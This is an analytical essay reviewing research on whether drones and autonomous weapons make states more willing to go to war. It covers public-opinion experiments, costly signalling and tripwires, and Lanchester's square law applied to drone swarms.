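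People chose drone strikes more often than attacks by ground troops, and about as often as strikes by crewed aircraft. A high risk of civilian casualties affected their choices more than the difference between drones and ground troops did, and so did a moderate or high chance of success. The prospect of success therefore mattered more than it had in 2012, which fits Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler's argument better. Republicans rated the attacks higher than Democrats did, 4.7 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale, but supporters of both parties preferred drones to ground troops.

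An experiment that makes people choose between two attacks doesn't let them reject both. The fear about automation is that it will lead people who would otherwise have preferred no attack to support one. Walsh and Schulzke acknowledge that an experiment which pushes people to authorise something can't show whether drones lower the threshold for using force.

Their main experiment on casualties comes closer, because each person judged a single plan on a seven-point scale from definitely not attacking to definitely attacking. It reused the Yemen story. In one version, people read that drones would attack and that no American personnel would be at risk. Another version used crewed aircraft that the militants probably couldn't hit, and a third used paratroopers. Walsh and Schulzke ran the experiment on 1,000 people from YouGov and 1,202 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do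 small tasks for pay.

In both samples, support for drones and for crewed aircraft didn't differ significantly, but support for paratroopers was lower. After adjusting for party, age and other traits, Walsh and Schulzke found that the odds of giving the plan the highest rating were 28 percent lower for paratroopers than for drones in the YouGov sample, and 35 to 37 percent lower in the other. If half the public would give a drone attack the highest rating, odds 28 percent lower imply that about 42 percent would give it to the same attack by paratroopers. If 80 percent would give it to the drone attack, about 74 percent would give it to the paratrooper attack.

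A shift of that size could decide the matter when opinion is closely divided, but probably not otherwise. Walsh and Schulzke point out that more than 70 percent of Americans favoured the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so George W. Bush's administration did not need to win people over by using more drones.

Respondents who had read about paratroopers expected more American casualties than those who had read about drones or aircraft, but all three groups gave similar estimates of success and of civilian casualties. This suggests that concern for soldiers explains the preference for drones. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the drone and aircraft stories had told readers that the risk to Americans was low.

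The result for crewed aircraft probably reflects decades in which American pilots rarely died in combat. If the public already regards an air war as safe, then much of the reduction in public opposition that people attribute to drones came earlier, with air superiority. In a war between two AI-capable states, both sides could shoot down many crewed aircraft, so drones might have a larger advantage over them in public support. None of these experiments described such a war.

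In another experiment, Walsh and Schulzke varied the purpose of the attack. Drones raised support across mission types, but the increase tended to be smallest for counterterrorism, at a time when Americans saw terrorism as the most pressing threat. People were apparently more willing to risk soldiers for goals they considered vital. If so, automation would raise support most for interventions the public considers optional. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones could, at the margin, let leaders fight more wars and more kinds of war.

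Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, used the Yemen story in a 2022 survey of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany. Walsh and Schulzke had combined the use of drones with the lack of risk to personnel. In the 2022 survey, one group read only that drones would attack, while another also read that no personnel would be at risk. The table shows the averages across all three countries, on scales from 1 to 7.

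| What respondents read | Support for the attack | Likelihood that the country's own soldiers would die |
|---|---|---|
| Paratroopers will attack | 3.77 | 5.07 |
| Drones will attack | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| Drones will attack and no personnel will be at risk | 4.06 | 3.46 |

Drones raised support by 0.23 points, or about 0.11 standard deviations, which is very small by the usual conventions. The effect came mostly from Poland and one of the two Italian surveys, and the German data showed no significant difference.

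The extra sentence about safety lowered people's estimate of the risk to soldiers by about half a point, but support rose by only 0.06, which isn't significant. If fear of casualties were driving people's judgments, support should have risen more. The word "drones" may have already removed most of the worry, and Alparone and colleagues suggest that casualties might stop mattering beyond a certain threshold.

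Even the people who read that no personnel would be at risk thought soldiers' deaths were only slightly less likely than not. Some may have read carelessly, and others may have expected the enemy to retaliate. Either way, a leader can't assume the public will believe a promise of a war without casualties.

Other groups in the same surveys read that drone strikes had often killed civilians, or that the targets might not be confirmed terrorists. These warnings cut support by 0.27 and 0.23 standard deviations, about twice as much as drones had added. Together with Walsh's 2012 result, this suggests that leaders gain more support by sparing foreign civilians than by sparing soldiers. If Gartzke is right that wars fought by machines tend to spread to civilians, the political advantage of using machines could disappear quite early in a war.

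### What people infer from the weapon

These experiments assume that readers of the two stories imagine the same war fought with different weapons, but they may not. Someone who reads that paratroopers will land in Yemen might picture hostages, a long stay or a government that considers the matter urgent, while someone who reads about drones might picture one night of strikes that soon drops out of the news. The two groups would then be judging different wars. Researchers use the term "information equivalence" for the requirement that the versions differ in readers' minds only in the intended way.

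*The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) argues that the earlier experiments, including Walsh's own, broke this requirement and probably overstated the effect of drones. Governments may use drones where ground troops would face the most danger, so readers who are told that a government chose drones learn about the battlefield as well as the attack.

McDonald and Walsh therefore repeated and extended the 2018 book's design in three new survey experiments. They told subjects that the weather had determined whether the attack used drones or ground troops, so subjects had no reason to infer anything from the choice about the stakes of the conflict or the strength of the enemy. Support for the attack no longer differed between the drone and ground-troop versions.

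The result considerably weakens the popular argument. The apparent increase in support from using drones was modest, and it disappeared when people couldn't infer anything from the choice of weapon. But this doesn't show that sparing soldiers has no effect on public support.

An experiment needs about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.11 standard deviations, the size of the European result. Walsh and Schulzke's YouGov sample had about 330 people per version, enough to reliably detect only a difference about twice as large. Three experiments that find no difference make a large effect unlikely, but they can't rule out one the size of the European result.

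Readers of the weather story may also conclude that the attack is too urgent to postpone, since the government sends soldiers instead of waiting until drones can fly. That would raise support for using soldiers and hide a preference for drones.

In real politics, too, presidents choose the weapon and voters can draw conclusions from that choice. Voters who take the use of drones as a sign that an operation will be short and limited are often right. A president could therefore find it easier to get approval for a drone campaign than for an invasion. This is consistent with McDonald and Walsh's result, which indicates that the difference comes from the kind of war voters expect. If the number of strikes grows, leaders might be using force more often because machines make limited operations possible, while the public stays as wary of large wars as before.

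Another dissertation, *Prone to Drone*, from Purdue University, found a different result. Its experiments varied the amount and type of risk, and participants saw drones as less risky than ground forces, which raised their support for using force. It recommends that policymakers who want support for an operation emphasise the low risk. McDonald and Walsh's criticism also applies here, unless the design stopped participants from imagining different wars, so the weather experiments seem a better guide to the effect of the weapon itself.

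All of these experiments measure how people react to deaths they expect, whereas Mueller studied how people react to deaths that have happened. The wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq were popular at the start and lost support as they went on, so measuring initial approval may miss the effect of automation. Suppose that 60 percent of the public backs a war whether or not machines do the fighting, but that after two years casualties have cut support to 35 percent in the war fought by soldiers, while support stays near 55 percent in the war fought by machines. An experiment at the outset would find no difference, but the leader with machines could fight for much longer, and one who foresaw this would be more willing to begin. Nobody has tested this with a survey experiment that follows people through a war, and this seems to be the most serious gap in the case against the popular argument.

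### Autonomous weapons and other publics

Drones have a human operator, and people's attitudes may change when the operator is gone. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, a thousand each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five EU countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images and recommending evacuation routes to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

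That last use was the least popular in all nine countries. Support for the other uses depended mainly on whether people expected AI to benefit society, and then on how hawkish they were. Moral objections to letting machines make life-and-death decisions mattered mostly for the fully autonomous system. Contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues had expected, people who saw AI as risky were somewhat more supportive of its military use, possibly because they thought their country needed it to keep up with others.

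This suggests that the last stage of automation could make a war less popular. Replacing a drone's remote operator with software saves hardly any more lives, but it moves the weapon into the category that people like least. A leader who cared only about public approval would stop at remotely operated drones. However, the survey asked about acceptable ways of fighting, and someone can accept AI targeting while opposing the war it's used in. The nine countries surveyed also don't include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where the public has seen these weapons in use.

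Experiments on what changes people's minds about autonomous weapons give different answers depending on the scenarios used. Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) criticised an experiment by Michael Horowitz because all its scenarios favoured the weapons, such as ones in which they protected American soldiers or worked better than the alternatives. It proposed adding civilian deaths, malfunctions and the fear that such weapons make war more likely. People had raised these concerns unprompted in an earlier survey, so part of the public already worries that autonomous weapons make war more likely. In written answers that the political science site Good Authority reported, supporters of autonomous weapons tended to mention protecting US troops, while critics tended to mention foreign civilians and machines' lack of conscience.

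*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, describes an experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The experiment varied the stated risk of hitting the wrong targets and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The public responded to the risk in similar ways in all four countries, though Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. The type of enemy made no significant difference, which is somewhat reassuring because nearly all the drone experiments involve terrorists in Yemen. But respondents were judging a weapon, and they might react very differently to the prospect of war with a state that can hit back.

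In the RAND dissertation's survey of Russians, robotic weapons made no significant difference to support for an intervention, and moral arguments affected support most. McDonald and Walsh also found no significant effect. The European surveys likewise suggest that moral arguments are strong, since warnings about civilians mattered more than the safety of soldiers. However, the Russian survey covers only one hypothetical intervention, and Russians may be guarded when a stranger asks them about war.

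People in several countries seem to care a good deal about whether a war is right and whom it kills, and rather little about whether machines fight it. If leaders simply followed public opinion, automation would only slightly affect their willingness to start a war.

### Whether leaders respond

Leaders may believe the public can't bear casualties. Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler found that this belief "is widely entrenched among policymakers and the elite", although their own evidence for it was mixed. Charles Hyde reached a similar conclusion about policymakers and senior officers. When Steven Kull and I. M. Destler interviewed senior American officials, the wish to avoid losing soldiers was a recurring theme.

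If these scholars are right, automation could still make leaders more willing to fight, because it removes a constraint that leaders believe in. Experiments on voters would miss this effect. A president who expects 200 deaths to end his career will hold back whether or not he is right, and will feel free to act once machines bring the expected number of deaths to zero. Hyde also thinks that the aversion to casualties officials attributed to the public was partly their own. If so, machines would also relieve officials of a personal burden, and better polling wouldn't change their behaviour.

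Some American conduct fits this account. The United States fought over Kosovo without ground troops, in the hope, as Michael Ignatieff put it, that there would be no casualties at all. George W. Bush began drone strikes outside traditional combat zones and sharply increased them in 2008. Barack Obama, who had promised to bring troops home from Iraq and Afghanistan, expanded the strikes dramatically in his first term, and Congress did little to supervise either president. The drone strikes, however, targeted militants in countries whose governments didn't go to war with the United States over them. They show leaders using force more often when it puts no soldiers at risk, but they provide little evidence about wars between states. Brunstetter and Braun argue that drones make small wars easier and major wars less likely, because they help prevent cycles of escalation between states.

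The evidence on decisions to stay out of a war is worse. Smith has observed that anyone can claim a government stayed out because it feared casualties, and that the government can hardly prove otherwise. These decisions would show most clearly how much fear of casualties restrains leaders, but nobody can separate that motive from the others.

Public opinion about drones sometimes makes leaders more careful. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* recounts how public anger at Obama's drone campaign encouraged him to require near certainty that a strike would kill no civilians. The same article reports a March 2021 survey in which people's views of a strike's legitimacy depended on its purpose and on whether other countries had a say in limiting it, as well as on soldiers' safety. A president who wants public approval therefore has reason to protect civilians and involve allies, who can slow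 a decision to use force.

The president acts through military officers, who also seem to pay attention to public opinion. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg showed in 2021 that public resistance makes them wary of recommending force. Soldiers may not want to be replaced, either. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter 2013) describes a survey in which people with military ties opposed autonomous weapons more strongly than the general public did, and active-duty troops opposed them most of all. That was before such weapons were in wide use, and troops who have faced swarms of enemy drones may think differently now.

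Over a longer period, automation might make leaders more reluctant to risk soldiers. Harvey Sapolsky and Jeremy Shapiro argue that each operation with few casualties leads the public to expect even fewer in the next. A president who has fought three campaigns without losing a soldier may find that 50 deaths in the fourth cause an outcry that 500 wouldn't have caused a generation earlier. That president might use machines freely in small conflicts but avoid any war that machines couldn't win by themselves. Yagil Levy thinks armed forces look for ways around the public's sensitivity to losses, for instance by speeding up decisions so that opinion has no time to form. Drones may have come partly from that search.

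Autocrats answer less to voters, so the argument about condolence letters applies to them more weakly, but they still have to find people to fight. RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* suggests that after the poor performance and low morale of its troops in Ukraine, Moscow might see robotic forces as a way to depend less on manpower. Such a government may value machines because they let it fight without calling up reluctant men, a benefit that would hardly show up in polls about approval for a war. Frank Sauer and Niklas Schörnig consider drones uniquely attractive to democracies, because elected officials can use them to fight without the political consequences of losing soldiers. But an autocracy short of willing recruits may have at least as strong a reason to want them, since they could let it start a war it couldn't man with soldiers.

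## Showing resolve without risking soldiers

The risk of soldiers' deaths restrains leaders, but it can also help them win a dispute without fighting. A rival that sees a government put its own people in danger has reason to think the government cares about the issue. If machines replace the soldiers, the rival may wrongly conclude that the government is bluffing and refuse a deal that both sides would prefer to war.

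### Threats that a bluffer wouldn't make

*Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) treats a state as resolved if pv − c is greater than zero, where p is its chance of winning, v is what the stake is worth to it and c is its cost of war. In this section v and c are amounts of money. Dividing pv − c by v gives the p − c_A of the earlier sections.

Suppose state A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war over a strait, and the war would cost it 3 billion dollars. A is willing to fight if the strait is worth more than 5 billion to it, because 0.6 × 5 = 3. State B doesn't know how much A values the strait. A will fight if it values the strait at 8 billion, but not at 4 billion. If A loses nothing by threatening war and then backing down, it will make the threat in both cases, so B learns nothing from it.

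Now suppose the threat costs A 5 billion to make, and B responds by giving up the whole strait. If A values the strait at 4 billion, it would lose 1 billion by making the threat, so it doesn't make it. If A values the strait at 8 billion, it gains 3 billion, more than the 1.8 billion it could expect from fighting. B can therefore believe the threat. To deter every bluffer, the threat must cost c/p, the value at which a state is only just willing to fight. It can cost less if B sometimes resists, because bluffs then succeed less often.

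Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, calls this sinking costs. The state pays in advance, for instance by mobilising troops, and doesn't get the money back if B gives way. A leader can also tie his hands by making a commitment that he would suffer for abandoning. If A values the strait at 4 billion, it expects to lose 0.6 billion by fighting, so its threat to fight is a bluff. But if its leader has promised voters to hold the strait, and breaking the promise would do him political damage equivalent to 1 billion, he would rather fight.

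In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. They never bluff with either kind of signal, but Fearon concedes that real crises don't always follow this logic.

A tripwire force combines two ways of showing resolve. It is a garrison too small to stop an invasion, but its destruction would draw its home country into the war. *Deterrence in the Drone Age* (Zegart 2014) says the thousands of troops the United States kept in Germany during the Cold War were there "to die" rather than to win a ground war. Washington paid to keep them there whether or not the Soviet Union attacked, and an attack would have killed so many Americans that a president could hardly have stayed out.

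### What losing a machine commits a state to

If B destroys twenty of A's drones on an ally's border, nobody from A has died and few voters will demand revenge. A's government can back down about as easily as it could before the attack, and B knows this when it decides whether to attack. The drones were also cheap, so sending them is weak evidence that A cares. Lin-Greenberg (2022) argues in *Wargame of Drones* that states show more restraint when drones are involved than when crewed aircraft are. That restraint may limit escalation after an attack, but it makes drones a poor tripwire for deterring one.

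Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain makes a broader version of this argument in her book *Cheap Threats*. The United States has reduced its costs of war by using volunteers, contractors, drones, allies and borrowed money, and she thinks opponents therefore learn little from its threats. She found that 55 percent of American threats meant to change an opponent's behaviour succeeded during the Cold War, compared with 25 percent afterwards.

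Sechser points out in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* that this comparison rests on only 19 cases. He also disputes three of the Cold War successes, including Syria's withdrawal from Jordan in 1970, which he attributes to broken-down tanks and fierce Jordanian resistance rather than American ships in the Mediterranean. Without those three, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 percent.

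Sechser also finds the logic odd, because an opponent has little reason to doubt that a state will use force if the state would lose little by doing so. He thinks opponents doubted the United States because the long ground war needed to make them give in would still have been a heavy burden. Muammar Gaddafi didn't have to guess about this in 2011, because Barack Obama had announced that he wouldn't send ground troops to Libya. On this view, A's drones make its threat of drone strikes believable, but by taking care to protect its soldiers, A may also show that it won't go any further.

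### Weak opponents and strong ones

Sterbenz and Trager argue that the effect of autonomous weapons on threats depends on how much harm the opponent can do. If B can do little damage to A's society and A can keep the war limited to machines, automation greatly lowers A's cost of war. Suppose it falls from 3 billion to 0.3 billion. A show of force that no bluffer would pay for then costs 0.5 billion instead of 5 billion. A also becomes willing to fight over any stake worth more than 0.5 billion to it, so B has less reason to suspect a bluff. Massing autonomous weapons on B's border can be convincing even though it costs little and puts nobody in danger.

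Believable threats don't necessarily lead to peace, though. Sterbenz and Trager expect strong states to start disputes over smaller issues, as A did in the earlier example when its cost of war halved. They also expect strong states to lose some of their other ways of showing resolve, since sending troops will seem out of proportion when machines are available. A leader could in theory prove his resolve by burning money, but none has ever been willing to.

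Private diplomacy may not show resolve either. A private demand can be persuasive because it risks prompting the other side to arm, find allies or strike first. A very powerful state has little to fear from these responses, so its demands reveal little about how much it cares about the issue. Political scientists call this "Goliath's curse".

A strong state can still show resolve by pointing to its record of carrying out threats, but it then has to protect that record. If B refuses a demand, A may choose war over a compromise that would make it look weak. B may also refuse an offer it would otherwise accept, to build a reputation for standing firm. Sterbenz and Trager think concern for reputation usually makes conflict more likely, although a good reputation also helps states communicate what they will fight for.

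When B can do serious harm to A, automation changes much less. Most of the cost of such a war comes from enemy attacks on cities, ports and power stations, and no foreseeable defence will stop every missile. If war would cost A 30 billion and a signal must cost 50 billion to deter every bluffer, sending a drone fleet for 200 million shows almost no resolve. Sterbenz and Trager give the extreme example of two nuclear powers, which they expect to keep using tripwire forces. They think risking lives will become a stronger signal as machines make it easier to avoid.

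The argument is theoretical, and the distinction between weak and strong opponents is less stable than it looks. If Gartzke is right that a losing side will look for people to attack, a weak state with long-range drones could inflict heavy losses on an opponent that expected few. Two AI-capable states would usually be able to hurt each other badly from the start. For them, the main danger is that a government thinks it has shown resolve by using machines when its rival is unimpressed.

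### Staying power

Zegart thinks rivals often care more about whether a state will keep fighting than whether it will start a war. Landing troops shows a government is willing to start, but the other side may decide to wait, expecting the public to tire of the losses. With drones, she writes, a government can credibly threaten to attack "all day long, with no risk to me".

Suppose a campaign with troops costs A 1 billion a month and one with drones costs 50 million. If the strait is worth 4 billion to A, B can expect A to give up on the troop campaign well before the end of a year, because a full year would cost 12 billion. A year of drone strikes would cost only 600 million, so B can't count on outlasting A.

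Her later paper, *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats*, develops this argument and adds that drones make punishment more certain as well as easier to sustain. She draws on criminology research that found red-light cameras reduced violations more than heavier fines and extra patrols did.

According to Stanford, where she works, Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers studying at two American military colleges between 2015 and 2017. The results suggested that costly threats may be less credible than theorists had assumed. Many of these officers probably came from countries on good terms with the United States, and they were judging hypothetical threats, so the survey is weak evidence of how a hostile government would react in a crisis.

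Zegart limits her claim to states with armed drones confronting states without them, and she is writing about future drones that can survive in defended airspace. An opponent that can shoot down many of the drones makes the campaign more expensive to sustain. Sterbenz and Trager accept that low costs can make threats credible, but they expect states to keep sending costly signals, though less costly ones.

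A threat also has to come with a promise to stop if the other side gives in. When A loses almost nothing by continuing a campaign, it has little reason to end it, so B may see no benefit in conceding. This commitment problem weakens Zegart's argument. The Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) summarises a study by Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto, who found that armed drones badly damage terrorist groups but are poor at conveying clear threats and assurances of restraint. Governments may be easier to reassure than terrorists, since they have embassies and can negotiate terms.

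### Evidence from crises and wargames

Past crises give some support to the idea that threats are less convincing when the state making them risks little. Post (2019), in *Flying to Fail*, studied 210 cases in which a state tried to force another to change its behaviour. Threats backed with aircraft succeeded less often than those backed with ships or ground forces. She attributes this to the lower cost and risk of sending aircraft, and to their small effect on the balance of power. But states may also send aircraft when they care less about the issue, and this could be why those threats fail more often.

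Whether a threat works may depend more on the balance of power than on the danger to soldiers. Post and Sechser's *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining* finds that mobilising forces makes threats more effective, probably because it shifts military strength in the area rather than because it makes backing down politically damaging. Machines can shift that strength as well as soldiers can.

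Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, shows how mobilising can tie a state's hands by making it stronger. If A values the strait at 4 billion and a mobilisation raises its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8, war goes from an expected loss of 0.6 billion to an expected gain of 0.2 billion. A is then willing to fight, even if the ships it sent are uncrewed. In Slantchev's model, however, some states can still bluff.

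Military officers don't treat crewed and uncrewed forces as interchangeable. In a wargame Lin-Greenberg ran, a rogue state had launched an intercontinental missile, and teams had to plan a show of force using a B-2 bomber or a similar uncrewed aircraft. Military Times reports that some chose the B-2 because it showed "skin in the game". Many teams asked to send both, the crewed bomber to show resolve and the uncrewed one to show capability. Lin-Greenberg left this scenario out of his paper, so it is closer to an anecdote than a measurement.

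The teams' preferences changed with the mission's purpose. *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) describes a game in which seven teams had to gather intelligence near a hostile border. Six sent only a drone, mostly to avoid risking a crew. The seventh added a crewed aircraft, partly because its members thought the enemy would be more reluctant to shoot it down. These games show what American officers expect to impress an opponent, but the opponent may react differently.

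In a wargame described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), crewed forces seemed better at deterring an attack, but replacing them with uncrewed ones didn't necessarily look like a weaker commitment. Players also adjusted their systems' autonomy to show resolve. Giving a weapon more autonomy could commit a state without risking its soldiers, because a government has less room to back down when the weapon will fire by itself. This works only if the rival knows about the setting and believes that nobody will secretly change it back.

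### Ships in a disputed strait

Suppose A sends thirty uncrewed ships to the strait and, a few weeks later, a destroyer with a crew of 300. If B is weak and war would cost A only 0.3 billion, the uncrewed ships are probably enough to show resolve. A would be willing to fight even if it valued the strait at only 4 billion, and B can work that out. The destroyer adds little to the threat and gives B a way to kill A's sailors.

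If B is strong, war might cost A 30 billion. If A values the strait at 40 billion, it then expects to lose 6 billion by fighting. B might attack one of the uncrewed ships to see how A responds. AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts* reports a survey of experts and the public in which 71 percent would shoot down a rival's drone in disputed territory, compared with 58 percent for a crewed aircraft. If A only protests the attack, B learns that losing machines doesn't commit A to retaliate.

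The destroyer changes the situation if losing its crew would make backing down worse for A's government than losing 6 billion. If A valued the strait at only 10 billion, it would expect to lose 24 billion by fighting, and B might reasonably doubt that 300 deaths would push A into war. A tripwire is most convincing when a state is already almost willing to fight.

Zegart's argument supports sending the uncrewed ships, because A could keep replacing them long after the destroyer had to go home. Post and Sechser's argument does too, if the ships carry enough missiles to substantially improve A's chance of winning. If they raise it from 0.6 to 0.8, A expects to gain 2 billion from war instead of losing 6 billion, so it no longer needs the destroyer to show that it will fight.

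Because A had machines available, B may take the decision to risk 300 people as a sign that A is serious, or it may conclude that A is reluctant because it sent machines first. *Naval War College Review*'s *Small Mobile Pieces of National Sovereignty?* (2024) notes that operators and adversaries are still working out how to regard uncrewed vessels, so A can't be sure how B will interpret its decision.

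With only uncrewed ships in the strait, B is more likely to attack, but A can choose not to retaliate. With the destroyer there, B is less likely to attack, but if it does, A will find it very hard to avoid a war. Fearon found the same trade-off between sinking costs and tying hands. If governments increasingly send machines to disputed places, they should expect more attacks on those machines. Whether the attacks lead to war will depend on how the owners respond.

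## Military strength that rivals cannot see

B may know exactly how much A values the strait and still misjudge how well A would fight, and so be badly wrong about p, A's chance of winning a war over it. Governments made such mistakes long before automation, as Russia did about the Japanese army in 1904. Automated combat could make them more common, because more of an armed force's strength would lie in its software.

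### Strength that lies in software

Analysts can count tanks in satellite images, judge a gun by its size, and watch crews train. A tank force also takes years to build, so last year's estimate is usually still roughly right.

A drone's performance can change overnight with a software update. According to the U.S. Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Russian manufacturers were still upgrading their drones in early 2026, and the ZALA Z-16E reconnaissance aircraft now uses machine vision to detect, identify and track targets automatically. A photograph might show some upgrades, such as new antennas, but it wouldn't show better target recognition.

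Few wars have shown how such software performs against an equal. The United States and Israel have used AI-enabled systems mainly against much weaker opponents, and Ukraine has used them to hold off a larger one, according to *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). These wars give a Chinese officer little help in estimating how American software would cope with Chinese jamming and decoys. The Americans may not know either, since the Pentagon can't yet confidently predict the effects of its own algorithms in sensitive uses, such as the networks that connect sensors to weapons, according to a paper on military AI that The Republic of Agora (2025) republished.

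A government that thinks a rival underrates its weapons can demonstrate them, as armed forces do with missiles. Lindsay (2024) applies the bargaining model to military AI in *The More Dismal Science* and points out that demonstrations don't work for weapons that depend on secrecy. Many plans for military AI rely on stealth and surprise, and a rival that has seen the capability can prepare a countermeasure. Cyberattacks have the same difficulty, because a hidden flaw in an enemy's network is useless once the enemy knows to fix it. Jensen (2024) treats the choice between revealing and concealing a new capability as a central problem for great powers in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*.

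Suppose B thinks that A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, but A has secret software that raises the chance to 0.85. Fighting would cause each side losses worth 0.1 of the stake. A therefore expects 0.75 of the stake from fighting, while B will concede no more than 0.7. If A reveals the software to get better terms, B will adapt and A's chance will fall back to 0.6, so A does better by keeping the software secret and fighting.

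### The multiplier in Lanchester's law

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., RAND, 2026) examines how AI might change four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. It compares quantity with quality using Frederick Lanchester's square law, formulated during the First World War, which defines a force's fighting strength as the lethality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Before machine guns and modern artillery, a force twice as large was about twice as powerful, according to the U.S. Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War*. Lanchester concluded that the new weapons made it four times as powerful. A larger force does more damage each minute and spreads the enemy's fire over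 more targets.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* recounts a RAND example in which 300 autonomous fighters meet 950 cheaper drones, and each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win.

The first minute of such a battle shows why. If each drone destroys one fighter per thousand minutes on average, the drones together destroy 0.95 fighters in the first minute, or 0.32 percent of the fighter force. The fighters destroy 2.7 drones, or 0.28 percent of the swarm. The fighters destroy almost three times as many machines as the drones do, but they are still losing the battle, and their position worsens because their force shrinks proportionally faster.

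Small changes in lethality can reverse the result. The table assumes that both sides fight to the finish.

| Lethality of a fighter compared with a drone | Strength of 300 fighters | Strength of 950 drones | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 720,000 | 902,500 | about 430 drones |
| 9 times | 810,000 | 902,500 | about 300 drones |
| 10 times | 900,000 | 902,500 | 50 drones |
| 11 times | 990,000 | 902,500 | about 90 fighters |
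| 12 times | 1,080,000 | 902,500 | about 120 fighters |

Satellite images can show 300 fighters on their airfields, but not whether each is worth nine drones or eleven in combat. A better targeting program could make that difference without any change to the airframe.

The range of plausible multipliers may be narrower than this. Burdette and colleagues took the figure of nine from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang, and they suggest it is about the best that any side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. If so, the 950 drones would not lose. But 850 drones would lose to fighters that were a little more than eight times as lethal, so the outcome of a closer contest would still be uncertain. A limit drawn from the first jets also may not apply to software.

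The square law is somewhat reassuring, because it gives numbers more weight than quality, and numbers are usually easier to observe. Overestimating a force's lethality by 10 percent inflates its estimated strength by 10 percent, while the same overestimate of its numbers inflates it by 21 percent. But cheap drones may be harder to count than fighters. The RAND researchers expect armed forces to treat them more like missiles, storing them for years and testing them occasionally, so a rival would see few of them on runways or in training. In the original example, the swarm stops winning if it has fewer than 900 drones, so a miscount of just over 50 would also reverse the forecast.

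Chinese military writers use the same law. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) summarises a March 2026 article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, that proposed winning with large swarms of cheap drones. The article accepts that morale, command and training also affect the result and are hard to quantify, although drones don't get tired. American and Chinese planners could therefore agree on the formula and still disagree about who would win, because each has to make its own estimate of the forces' quality.

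### When both sides expect to win

If p_A is A's estimate of its own chance of winning and p_B is B's estimate of A's chance, no settlement satisfies both sides when

p_A − p_B > c_A + c_B.

This is war by mutual optimism. As in the earlier example of two states that disagreed about strength, reducing the losses from war can leave no deal that both states would accept. If one state puts its chance of winning at 0.60 and its rival puts that chance at 0.45, they can settle when each expects to lose 0.1 of the value in dispute by fighting, but not when each expects to lose 0.05.

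Uncertainty about software can easily open a gap of that size. In the Lanchester example, A's fighters win if each is worth a little more than ten drones. Suppose B thinks the multiplier is equally likely to be anything from 6 to 12, which gives A a 33 percent chance of winning. A has seen good results from its latest software and thinks the multiplier is equally likely to be anything from 8 to 14, which gives it a 66 percent chance. The two ranges overlap heavily, but the estimates of A's chance differ by 0.33, and even war costs of 0.15 for each side would be too small to make a deal possible.

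The political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay object that such a gap shouldn't persist among rational leaders. If B is ready to fight, B has probably seen good results from its own weapons, so A should lower its estimate, and B should reason the same way about A. In a 2007 paper they modelled a crisis in which war occurs only if both states choose it, and found that mutual optimism never led to war.

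The weak point is the assumption that both states must choose war, since one state can start a war alone, as Japan did by attacking Pearl Harbor. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), therefore assume that either state can reject a settlement and use force. They use mechanism design, a branch of economics, to prove what can happen under every bargaining procedure, including talks with a mediator. When either state can use force, war becomes possible again, and what the states are uncertain about matters a great deal.

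If everyone knows that A has a 0.6 chance of winning but neither side knows the other's cost of war, an arbitrator can propose giving A 0.6 of what is in dispute and B 0.4. Each side expects that same share from war, minus its costs, so both accept whatever their costs are. When only the costs are unknown, some procedure can therefore always keep the peace. But a procedure that always keeps the peace can't give more to a more resolved state, because every state would then claim to be resolved. To gain from its resolve, a state has to risk war, as A did with its demands in the earlier examples.

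When the uncertainty is about strength, the arbitrator has no agreed odds of victory on which to base a proposal. Suppose each state's weapons range from poor to excellent, and only their owner knows how good they are. An A with the best possible weapons expects to beat an average B with probability 0.6, and a B with the best possible weapons expects the same against an average A. If war costs each side 0.05, the strongest A must get at least 0.55 to stay at peace. Weaker versions of A would all claim to be the strongest, so any peaceful settlement must give every A at least 0.55 on average. By the same reasoning, it must give every B at least 0.55. The two shares add up to 1.10, which is more than the total of 1 they have to divide.

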